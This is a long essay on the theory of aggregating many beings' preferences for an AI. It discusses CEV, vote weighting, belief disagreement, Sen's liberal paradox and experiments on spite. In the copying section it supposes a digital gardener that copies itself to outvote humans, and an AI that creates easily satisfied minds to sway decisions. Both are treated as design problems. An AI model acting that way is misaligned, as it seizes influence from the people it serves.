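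Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could satisfy almost everyone. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of resources, total welfare would be nearly as high as if they had everything, and the remaining 0.01% of a vastly richer world could still make humans very well off. But a rule that maximises total welfare would rule out this compromise, because it would require giving the super-beneficiaries the last 0.01% too.

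Range normalisation would limit the power of a single monster, but a million copies of it would still have a million times as much influence as one human. Copying causes the same problem for voting. Suppose a digital gardener who wants to cover the field with computers joins Ada, Ben and Cleo. It loses the vote three to one. If it makes three copies of itself that share its view, they win four to three.

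The group could limit copying, require permission for it, or close the list of voters on a fixed date, though a fixed list would also exclude children born later. The group could instead make all copies of a mind share one vote, so that each of the four gardeners has a quarter. This works well while they are identical, but after ten years of separate experiences they may disagree about almost everything. Someone then has to decide when a copy has become a different being. If the copy gets a full vote at that point, a gardener can still gain votes by making copies and waiting for them to diverge.

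These limits are easier to justify for a being's say in decisions than for the weight given to its interests. If four identical minds are in pain, there is no obvious reason to count only a quarter of each one's pain. A designer could therefore split one vote among them while giving full weight to their suffering. This would not solve the problem that resources go to whichever minds gain the most from a given amount.

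Moret proposes that the AI follow only the preferences of beings who exist at the time of each decision. If it instead chose whatever action best satisfied everyone who would exist afterwards, it could create huge numbers of minds with very easily satisfied preferences and ignore everybody else. Under Moret's rule, new beings join the group once they exist, so the current members can foresee how creating them would change later decisions and can reject the proposal.

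This rule stops the AI from filling the group with easily satisfied minds on its own initiative, but an existing majority can still create allies to strengthen its position. The gardener and its three copies have four votes out of seven, so they could approve a fifth.

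## Giving more weight to those who know more

Weights could also depend on how well informed someone is, not only on sentience. A designer who expects many mistakes like Fred's request for the wrong box can give more weight to those who know more, or can ask what everyone would want if they were informed. CEV does the latter. Giving more weight to the informed is a much older idea, and its defenders have mostly had elections in mind.

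### Plural voting

In an 1859 pamphlet, the philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled labourer should have two and a lawyer or physician five or six. He treated occupation and education as rough signs of good judgement, and did not think wealth alone deserved extra votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he insisted that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community, because he expected any class with a majority to legislate in its own interest.

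Jason Brennan revived the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that because voters impose their choices on others by force, citizens have a right to competent government, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. One scheme he considers would give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

David Estlund had already replied to this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule, an inference he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He holds that authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and he doubts that any list of the wise would meet that standard. He also argues that educated people may share biases, connected with their class or race, that nobody has yet identified, and that these could cancel out the benefit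 of their knowledge. Brennan answers that people mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country, and that uninformed voters often support policies that hurt them. His answer is less reassuring for hens, because their owners may be well informed but have their own interests at stake.

### Weights for questions with a correct answer

Suppose the neighbours want to know whether the clay under their field will hold water, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight votes on such a question, assuming that both answers are equally likely at the start and that voters make mistakes independently.

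If a voter is right with probability p, her vote multiplies the odds of the answer she chooses by p/(1 − p). A voter who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. To find the final odds on "yes", the designer multiplies the ratios of everyone who voted yes and divides by the ratio of each person who voted no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

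| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

One voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of 2.03 for five voters who are each right 60% of the time. Six of them would outweigh her. If her vote and the five others count equally and a coin settles ties, the group is right about 77% of the time. With the best weights it is right 90% of the time, because her vote always decides the outcome. A voter who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, since her vote is evidence for the other answer.

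The weights are valid only if the voters form their opinions independently. If the five all got their opinion from the same neighbour, their votes together are worth no more than one. The designer also needs to know each voter's p, which usually requires a record of similar questions whose answers have since become known.

This derivation does not carry over to differences in what people value. When Cleo prefers the meadow to the pond, she is not estimating a fact that the surveyor could estimate better. Giving the surveyor five times her weight may improve the forecast about clay, but doing so when deciding how to use the field moves the result towards what he happens to like, and his knowledge of clay is no reason to satisfy his tastes. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers could apply the formula to them, but there is no agreed record of past answers from which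 to estimate anyone's p.

The designer can instead let the surveyor's knowledge change what the others ask for. Ben gives the pond 10 because he expects it to contain water, and he might give a dry pit 0. If the weighted votes put the chance of water at 50%, his expected score for the pond falls to 5. He then prefers the meadow, which he scores at 9, and his weight stays at 1.

Brennan has since proposed a similar method for elections, called enlightened preference voting. Citizens state their preferences, take a quiz and give details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate what a public with the same demographic makeup would have wanted if everyone had scored full marks.

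### Spread, muddle and distance

CEV is also based on what people would want if they knew more, but it allows for changes far beyond learning the facts in a quiz. The larger these changes are, the less reliable the prediction becomes. Yudkowsky accounts for this by discounting for spread, muddle and distance.

If the best model of Fred gives him a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread. It is muddled if he would not want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. Its distance depends on how hard it would be to explain to him. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

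Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. He wanted all three to weaken a request to do something much faster than a request not to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering humanity into one narrow future excludes almost all the others, so a mistake there does more harm than a mistake in ruling out one narrow future, which leaves most of the others open.

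He gave no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose great distance cuts a "do this" preference to a tenth of its strength and a "don't do that" preference only to half. Ada's distant self wants standing stones in the field with a strength of 10, which shrinks to 1. Cleo's ordinary wish to keep the field clear has a strength of 3, so it outweighs Ada's. If Cleo instead wants the stones and Ada's distant self objects, with the same strengths, the objection shrinks only to 5 and outweighs Cleo's wish.

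The discount brings back some of the unequal weighting that extrapolation was supposed to avoid. The hunter-gatherer Fred's volition about what code an AI should run is more distant than an engineer's, so his positive wishes count for less. His objections are discounted less, so he keeps more power to prevent things than to propose them.

Yudkowsky wanted much stricter limits on humans acting for one another than on an AI. A person helping a friend, Fred, should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too inclined to interfere with them for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. An AI may go further on this view, but it must not guess when a volition is too chaotic. A young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

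### Could reflection make values worse?

Baum doubts that careful thought reliably improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that bringing people into existence can harm them but that benefiting them in this way is not good. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. He presumably didn't want this before he studied the question, so Baum thinks idealisation made his values worse. Moral philosophers tend to accept whatever conclusions follow from an intuition, and some of them may have had better values before they did so.

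A defender of CEV can answer that Benatar alone would not decide the outcome, because coherence falls when other people's volitions actively oppose his. This answer works if he is an outlier, but Baum says that whether such cases are outliers is an empirical question that may not yet have an answer. The discounting rule would help Benatar's side a little, because "don't have children" is a request not to do something.

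Another answer is that calling values "worse" requires a standard. If the standard is present common sense, reflection can never improve on it, and the first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it would count as having changed for the worse. But a defender who says that reflection improves values needs a standard too. CEV is meant to take this standard from the people themselves, by including only those parts of a person that she would want included. Someone who distrusts long chains of philosophical argument could in principle keep them out of her own extrapolation. The designer would still have to decide whether to ask her as she is now or after some reflection, and her answers might differ.

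The method of reflection also matters. Yudkowsky wanted to model people as growing up together because he expected this to make them nicer. Baum points out that groups also suffer from groupthink and favouritism towards their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy. The designer also has to choose how long the reflection lasts and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

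A further difficulty, raised by the philosopher David Sobel in 1994, is that some lives depend on not knowing about others, such as life in a closed religious community whose members have little idea of the alternatives. Nobody can know such a life from the inside while also knowing all the alternatives, so there may be no single informed person to consult. Peter Railton's version of idealisation relies on what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. This avoids part of a related problem, because an informed Fred might enjoy philosophy and still recommend fishing to the Fred who has never read any. For a cow, this version requires an adviser who knows what it is like to be her, and humans lack that knowledge.

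### When beliefs and values both differ

Until people are fully informed, they still disagree about facts as well as values. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case, although Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler observe that much disagreement comes from different beliefs.

Suppose Ada and Ben can have a ditch dug that will either drain a field or flood it. Ada wants the field dry and is 90% sure the ditch will drain it, while Ben wants it wet and is 90% sure the ditch will flood it.

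| | Field drains | Field floods | What each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +10 | −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 11 = 7.9 |
| Ben | −11 | +10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 11 = 7.9 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | |

Both want the ditch, so the Pareto principle requires the collective ranking to favour it. But the ditch lowers the total by 1 whatever happens, and they agree only because at least one of them has badly misjudged the odds.

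Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement spurious when people favour the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all favour a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life and welcome that. The others expect only a little extra convenience and would hate to lose their traditions. He argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. An outsider who relies on people's preferences should also look at their reasons, and here the reasons conflict. The outsider has no reason to oppose the bridge either.

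Voting rules can produce the same pattern. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each side believes more than two thirds of voters agree with it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that sharing a range of beliefs is not enough to prevent this. Suppose Ada and Ben both think the chance of draining could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and each supports whatever looks good on at least one figure in that range. They will again both support the ditch.

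#### Why fixed weights fail

The conflict with the Pareto principle arises even without such odd agreements. Suppose the designer gives Ada and Ben fixed positive weights and uses a single probability q that the ditch will drain the field. A side bet might affect only Ada, who gains 1 if the field drains and loses 8 if it floods. She expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so she wants the bet, and Ben doesn't care. The strong Pareto principle then requires the designer to approve, which is possible only if q is above 8/9. Repeating this with different stakes shows that q must be exactly 0.9, Ada's own probability. Similar bets that affect only Ben require q to be 0.1. Since q can't be both, the designer must either give Ada or Ben zero weight or abandon the Pareto principle.

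Economists have proved general versions of this result since 1979. In Mongin's version, if the collective ranking obeys the same expected utility axioms as the individual rankings, the weak Pareto principle leads to some form of dictatorship and the strong Pareto principle leads to a contradiction.

Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that allowing people to be unsure of their own probabilities helps very little. In his model, each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible and larger for the less plausible. She accepts a plan if, for every probability, the plan's expected gain plus the penalty is at least zero, so implausible probabilities rarely deter her. Someone still receives a weight of zero unless everyone shares at least one most plausible probability. If Ada's most plausible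 probability is 50% and Ben's is 51%, the designer must give one of them a weight of zero, even if each considers the other's probability almost as plausible.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) divides the utilitarian solutions into those that relax the rationality conditions and those that relax the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. The designer can then average people's beliefs and add up their utilities separately. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines this with range normalisation. If the average probability is 50%, a designer who averages beliefs this way would reject the ditch, but would also refuse Ada her side bet, even though it affects nobody else.

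Averaging beliefs can also lose knowledge. Suppose one person knows that the first of three horses cannot win, another knows that the second cannot, and each divides the remaining probability equally. The average gives the third horse only a 50% chance, although their combined knowledge implies that it must win. Multiplying their probabilities for each horse and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the third horse a 100% chance.

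Mongin gives a case in which even unanimous beliefs are misleading. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Anyone who drew a white ball would say there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both say 10%, both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their answers would still give 10%. If the two hear each other's answers, they can work this out, so the designer should let people share what they know before combining anything. Some disagreements will remain, because not all come from differences in information.

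### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and are choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both. They want a policy that neither could improve, in its own judgment, without making the other worse off. He proves that, under such a policy, the machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and shift priority over time towards whichever party better predicted the machine's observations.

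The reason is visible in the sum that the machine maximises. Before it observes anything, each party's expected utility is an average over possible observations, using that party's probabilities. When a particular observation o occurs, the part of the sum that still matters is

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where w is a party's starting weight, P(o) the probability it gave to the observation and E[U | o] the utility it now expects. Each starting weight has been multiplied by a probability. Suppose Ada and Ben start with weights of 0.5, and something happens to which Ada gave a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A second such event makes them 0.9 and 0.1, and after ten Ada's weight is 59,049 times Ben's.

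*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would rather bet the whole cake on it than split the cake equally.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Actual total |
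|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 |

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet, because it gives Alice the whole cake whatever the colour if her weight is above 2/3, and never does otherwise. If the weights start equal and shift with what the robot observes, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and a green one lowers it to 0.1, so the robot settles the bet as agreed. The impossibility results do not apply here because they assume that the robot's utility function does not change with what it observes.

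By Mongin's standard, however, the agreement to bet is spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob are certain to lose 10 between them, as the last column shows. Whether to permit the bet depends on what the procedure is for. Critch and Russell want rival nations to share one AI instead of racing to build two. Each nation will judge an offer by its own beliefs, so permitting such bets can help them agree. But a designer who cares about how well the parties' lives actually go has a reason to refuse the bet.

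The arithmetic resembles that of the competence weights, but those changed only what the group believed about the clay. Here, good predictions give a party more influence over whose wishes the machine serves, so an ignorant party loses most of its influence. If it gives every event a 50% chance while an expert gives 90% to one outcome each time and is right nine times out of ten, the expert has about 40 times its weight after ten events. A cow has made no bet, and other parties' better predictions don't lessen her discomfort. Applying the rule to her would take away her influence under a deal she could not have accepted.

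Critch lists several gaps in the theorem, even for parties who can bargain. It doesn't determine which starting weights they should choose. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she might reasonably offer him some of her weight in return for it, but the theorem doesn't cover that trade. Parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. Critch and Russell add that whoever loses the bet must remain willing to keep the agreement afterward.

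### Options that people have not conceived of

A person can be uninformed in a deeper way, by never having thought of a possibility. Someone who has never conceived of ponds, unlike someone who is certain that there will be no pond, has no view either way and acts as if neither a pond nor its absence mattered. Most of the theory above does not cover such a person, because it assigns everyone a probability or a utility for every possibility.

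In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) design a procedure for such cases. They distinguish information from awareness with the example of a building site near a railway station. The remark that diggers may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb contains no information, because it is true whatever happens. But it can make a buyer think of bombs for the first time, and she can then ask how likely they are and what a delay would cost.

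In the procedure, participants first report what each option is worth or costs to them, in whatever terms they can conceive. A mediator sends everyone a list of all the considerations mentioned, and participants revise their reports. This repeats until nobody wants to add anything. The mediator then chooses the option with the highest total value given all the considerations raised. Payments give participants a reason to be honest. If only one participant raises awareness to the final level, the others pay her a reward proportional to how much the new considerations could affect the total. Participants can hide considerations they have thought of but cannot report ones they have never conceived, so the rewards only have to discourage silence.

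Pram and Schipper assume that everyone's utility rises one for one with money and that each person's values are private. The first assumption makes money the common scale, which brings a bias towards the rich. They also note that someone who suspects she hasn't thought of everything may refuse to take part, for fear of paying for other people's ideas.

The procedure can pool only ideas that some participant has already had. CEV is more ambitious, since the AI could find options that no living person has thought of. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Under range normalisation, however, new options can change the result even when nobody chooses them, as the paddock did. A designer using that method must therefore decide whether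 to set everyone's scale before or after the AI has finished generating options for the field.

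## Handling preferences for power over other people

Better information corrects requests based on mistakes, but it may not change a wish to control someone else. Ada could know everything about Ben and still want to run his life. Her wish is a power preference, which is a kind of external preference, or preference about what happens to other people. A designer has to decide whether to count such wishes at all.

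### Ruling, outranking, imposing and harming

Ada might want to give Ben orders, whatever the orders are. She might want a higher position than his, or want him to live by her religion. These are all power preferences. Or she might simply want him to suffer, which is hostile but needn't involve any control. The four wishes also differ in whether two people can both have them satisfied.

If Ada has the final say over everything Ben does, Ben can't have the final say over Ada. They could split the territory, with Ada deciding what Ben eats and Ben deciding when Ada sleeps, but then neither rules the other outright. Rank works in the same way, since only one of two people can stand higher on a single scale. A designer can often settle a quarrel over bread by baking more of it, but no amount of wealth creates a second top place. (Different scales help a little. Ada can be the best gardener and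 Ben the best singer.)

Two people's wishes to impose a way of life on others conflict only when the ways of life differ. If Ada and Ben both want everyone to rest on Saturdays, both can get what they want, but Cleo has to rest then even if she doesn't want to. Wishes to harm can also be satisfied together, with even worse results, because Ada and Ben can each succeed in hurting the other.

Preferences for rank tend to cancel in a sum with equal weights. Suppose each person gains 1 for everyone below them and loses 1 for everyone above them. Each pair then adds 1 and subtracts 1, so every strict ranking has a total of zero, the same as equality. If each person instead loses 2 for everyone above them, each pair lowers the total by 1. Ten people form 45 pairs, so any strict ranking of them has a total of −45, which is worse than equality's zero.

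### Ten people who would each like to rule

Suppose ten people each value ruling the other nine at 1, being ruled at 0 and living as equals at e. A dictatorship has a total value of 1 whoever rules, because the nine subjects add nothing. Equality has a total of 10e, which is higher whenever e is above 0.1.

| Value of equality, e | Total under equality | Total under any one dictator | What the sum favours |
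|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | Equality |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | A tie |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | A dictatorship, without settling whose |

Below the threshold, all ten dictatorships tie. Under anonymity, the group can't choose between them by name, but it could draw lots. Each person would then have a one in ten chance of ruling, worth 0.1 in expectation, so all ten prefer the lottery to equality exactly when dictatorship has the higher sum. For n people the threshold is 1/n. With eight billion people, that is so low that equality has the higher sum if people like it even slightly.

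Small differences between people break the tie in favor of whoever wants power most, which is unattractive. If one of the ten values ruling at 1.01, maximizing the sum makes that person dictator. Unequal weights also affect who becomes dictator, and they make dictatorship more likely. If person i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to W, the dictatorship of i scores wᵢ and equality scores eW, so maximizing the sum favors i's rule over equality whenever e is below i's share of the total weight. Suppose one being has a weight of 11 and nine others have 1 each. The first being has 11/20 of the total weight, so it becomes dictator even if all ten value equality at 0.5.

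The number e also depends on what people believe. Someone may want to rule only because she fears being ruled. If she knew that equality would last, she might value it almost as highly as ruling, which would raise e towards 1. Extrapolation could remove many such wishes for power, though not a wish to rule for its own sake.

CEV might discard a person's wish to be dictator without a special rule, because in a group of ten that wish has one supporter and nine opponents. The protection is weaker against a group. Suppose six people can rule the other four. Each ruler values this at 0.9, the other four value it at 0, and everyone values equality at 0.5. Rule by the six then beats equality by 5.4 to 5. If any six would do, 210 possible ruling groups tie. But if six of them share a language and want to rule only with one another, their group alone gets the highest total, which determines who rules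 whom. When someone wishes to dominate beings who have no standing, such as cows in a procedure that counts only humans, the victims' opposition isn't counted.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Some people want to control only what another person does in private. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with a common complaint about majority rule, that a nosey majority could decide the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back. Sen proved that even the Pareto principle, which applies only when everybody agrees, can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty.

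His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. According to a passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy the book, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

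Sen's liberty condition is that at least two people each have a pair of options on which the collective ranking must follow their own preference. Prude's pair is reading the book himself or nobody reading it. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude". Lewd's pair is reading it himself or nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd". Each option ranks below another, so no option is best. Unlike Arrow's theorem, the argument does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives.

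Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that a stronger form of liberty is inconsistent even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ada wants her shirt to match Ben's, Ben wants his to differ from hers, and each has the right to choose their own shirt. If both wear white, Ben will switch to blue, then Ada will switch to blue to match him. Ben will then switch back to white, and so will Ada, which returns them to where they started. Each right covers only one person's shirt, but each person's preference about their own shirt depends on what the other is wearing.

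Gibbard's remedy was to let people waive their rights. Prude can use his right to move from "Prude reads" to "nobody reads", but Lewd can then use his own right to move from there to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes less than where he started. Prude therefore waives his right, and the ranking from best to worst is "Prude reads", "Lewd reads", "nobody reads", with no cycle. In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Karni (1976) describes the proposal as a reformulation of the principle of liberalism that makes it consistent with Sen's other conditions.

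Prude therefore reads a book he hates so that Lewd can't read a book he would enjoy. The two might sign a contract to do this, but somebody would have to check that Prude was reading. Sen preferred to weaken the Pareto principle. In 1976 he pointed out that a person can hold a preference about someone else's private affairs and still not want it to count. If Lewd regards Prude's reading as Prude's own business, Lewd can withdraw his wish that Prude read the book, and the unanimous preference that caused the cycle disappears. Lewd then reads the book. One person who respects the others' rights in this way is enough to restore consistency.

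Other critics rejected Sen's description of liberty. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted his proof but denied that his condition captured liberalism. Sen answered them in 1971 in a reply under the same title. Robert Nozick argued that a right lets its holder fix some feature of the world, and the group chooses among whatever remains. In his view, the right itself doesn't rank outcomes. The economist Suzumura traces a long line of work that developed this idea using games, in which having a right means having certain moves available. *A Sort of Paretian Liberalism* also follows Nozick, treating liberty as the freedom to fix certain personal features of the world.

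If each man has his own copy and decides for himself, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Treating rights as moves removes the inconsistency from the ranking, but people can still end up with an outcome that they all like less than another. A designer who wants to protect private choices sometimes has to accept such an outcome or act on wishes like Lewd's.

### Paying to make others poorer

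In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested how often people reduce someone else's income when they gain no money by it. The 116 participants, mostly students, played anonymously in groups of four. They first built up different amounts of money by betting. Two of the four also received openly announced gifts because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then "burn" the others' money by paying between 2p and 25p of their own for each pound destroyed.

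In an experiment at Warwick University, 62.5% of the players paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The price of burning made little difference until it reached 25p. Most burners took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, which Zizzo and Oswald call rank egalitarianism. Players who had received no gifts also cared whether the others deserved their money. Much of the burning therefore looks like an objection to an unfair distribution, and it gave the burners no control over anyone.

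Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports a related experiment that carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player in each group. Almost half the players still burned money, eliminating about 23% of the others' earnings, and about three in four were rank egalitarians.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, gave both players the same expected income to rule out unfairness as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings for free. In one version, the partner could see how much they had destroyed. In the other, a random draw also destroyed some money, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible. Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when it was visible and in 39.4% when they could hide it. Players who had reason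 to think they had earned less than their partner didn't destroy noticeably more, which counts against envy as the explanation. But some players may have attacked first because they expected to be attacked.

Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann then tried a single round in which people had to pay to destroy money. They reported in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) that significantly more people destroyed money when nature might have destroyed it anyway. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, give the rates as 25.8% when nature might have done so and 10% otherwise. Of the people in that 25.8%, 56.3% expected their partner to destroy their money too.

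One way to separate fear from spite is to let only one player destroy. Jeon and Mago review several such experiments, and the results don't agree.

| Game | Both players can attack | Only one can attack |
|---|---|---|
| First-strike game over several rounds | 77.8% | 0% |
| First-strike game played once | about half | 4% |
| One-sided destruction game from 2012 | – | 15.5% |
| Online game with over 400 Americans, 2026 | – | about 11% |

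In the two first-strike games, an attack also disarms the victim, so a frightened player has a good reason to go first. Almost nobody attacked a player who couldn't strike back. People who attack from fear are acting on a belief about the other player, so a procedure based on what they would want with accurate beliefs could exclude most of this hostility. The last two rows suggest that roughly one in ten people will still destroy money when they have nothing to fear.

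*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy and destroyed about 20% of what they could have. The frequency of destruction ranged from 14% in games about cooperation and punishment to 60% in games designed to study feuds. Fair procedures made destruction less frequent. Being observed by others also did, though this finding is less certain. Publication bias doesn't seem to have inflated these figures.

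The same choice can have several motives, which Jeon and Mago write as terms in one utility function. Let d be 1 if a player destroys δ of the other's money and 0 if she doesn't, and let d′ be the other player's decision. If the two finish with π and π′, her utility is

U = π + s(π, π′) + αd + βδd + r(d′)d.

The first term is her own money, and the second is her concern about who has more. The α term is her pleasure in destroying, the β term is her pleasure in the damage done, and the last term is her response to an attack she has suffered or expects. An experimenter observes only d. A designer who wants to remove spite needs to know α and β, but a record of behaviour is rarely enough to identify them.

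None of these games let anyone give orders, convert the others or take a permanent place above them, so they provide evidence about harm and, less directly, about rank, but give a designer little evidence of how many people want to rule. They also show that hostility depends on the setting. In experiments by Michal Bauer and colleagues with over 10,000 participants, which Jeon and Mago also review, destruction rose from roughly 4% among individuals to 13% when responsibility was spread across a group, and fell markedly when people had to justify their choice in discussion. A procedure that measures everyone's wishes in secret might therefore record more hostility than a public meeting would.

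When preferences are added together, even weak hostility can decide the result. A player who pays 25p to remove £1 from someone must value that loss at 25p or more. If money is the common scale and five such people want the same person to lose £1, their gains come to at least £1.25. That exceeds the target's loss, so the sum favours taking the pound. This is much more likely when hostile people agree on a target. In the online game with Americans, learning the other player's political party increased destruction by both Democrats and Republicans.

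### Filters defined in advance

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, proposed in 1977 that the sum should leave out clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarian ethics on goodwill towards others, and thought that goodwill towards a sadist gave nobody a reason to help him be cruel. The sadist's wishes for food and company still count in full.

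Ronald Dworkin excluded a wider range of preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He argued that utilitarianism treats people as equals only if it ignores all external preferences, including kind ones. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own, which Dworkin called double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that the procedure counts each admirer's preference only once, and that excluding it would leave something the admirer wants uncounted.

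Sen's example shows how much can depend on the filter. We can give Prude a score of 10, minus 5 if he reads the book and minus 10 if Lewd does. Lewd gets 5 if he reads it himself and 10 if Prude does.

| Outcome | Everything counts | No external preferences | Only Prude's external preference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 10 | 0 | **10** |
| Prude reads | **15** | −5 | 5 |
| Lewd reads | 5 | **5** | 5 |

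(Prude's values start from 0 in the middle column, which doesn't affect the order.) With no filter, the sum is highest when Prude reads the book. Dworkin's filter gives the book to Lewd, as a liberal would want, but both men would rather Prude read it. The filter therefore violates the Pareto principle when the principle covers all their preferences. A designer can restate the principle to cover only filtered preferences, and may have a good reason to do so here. Prude wants to shield Lewd from the book and Lewd wants to corrupt Prude with it, so their agreement is an example of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. In the last column, the designer treats Prude's worry as kindly concern and Lewd's wish as malice. The book then goes unread, so the outcome depends on how the designer classifies one man's motive.

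Removing every external preference does the most damage to beings without standing. In a procedure that counts only humans, hens' only protection is what humans want for them. With no filter, five strong opponents of cruelty with 100 points each could outweigh ninety-five other people with 1 point each, by 500 to 95. But if the ninety-five favour cruel farming only because it makes their meat cheaper, their preference is about their own meals, so Dworkin's filter keeps it and removes the opponents' 500 points, and cruel farming wins by 95 to 0. The same filter removes a parent's hopes for her child and a citizen's wish that strangers should have basic rights.

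A designer could instead remove only anti-altruistic preferences, those for others to be worse off, which is close to Harsanyi's proposal. Many people might accept this as a compromise, since most care more about running their own lives than about running anyone else's. This filter would keep people's concern for hens and children. It is hard to apply to rank, however, because the outcomes that satisfy Ada's wish to stand above Ben on a single scale are exactly those in which Ben stands below her. Punishment raises a similar problem. A designer could count the wish to deter attackers and the victim's wish for redress but exclude a bystander's wish that wrongdoers suffer, but many bystanders would call that wish justice. Envy is also hard to identify, since Zizzo and Oswald's players who burned undeserved gifts may have been envious or enforcing fairness, and a filter that removed their preference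 as envy could be removing a moral view.

The definitions also have to cover preferences that look personal. Dworkin's example is a white student whose wish for white classmates is about his own surroundings but depends on his contempt for black people. Dworkin didn't expect any voting system to separate personal preferences from external ones, and he thought individual rights should protect people from decisions likely to rest on external preferences.

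### Letting the holder or the target decide

In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), Robert Goodin compared such limits on outcomes with filters on what goes into a decision. He argued that this filtering, which he called laundering, can respect people, because someone's expressed wishes may conflict with their other wishes. If a man resents his neighbour's success but wishes he didn't, leaving out the resentment follows his own judgement about himself.

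CEV applies the same idea when it leaves out Fred's plan to kill Steve because the plan goes against Fred's own view of hatred. Sen's remedy for the paradox also leaves the decision to the holder of the preference. Neither approach requires the designer to define malice or conflicts with what the holder wants on reflection. But both depend on the holder's cooperation, so if Fred approved of his hatred, CEV would keep it.

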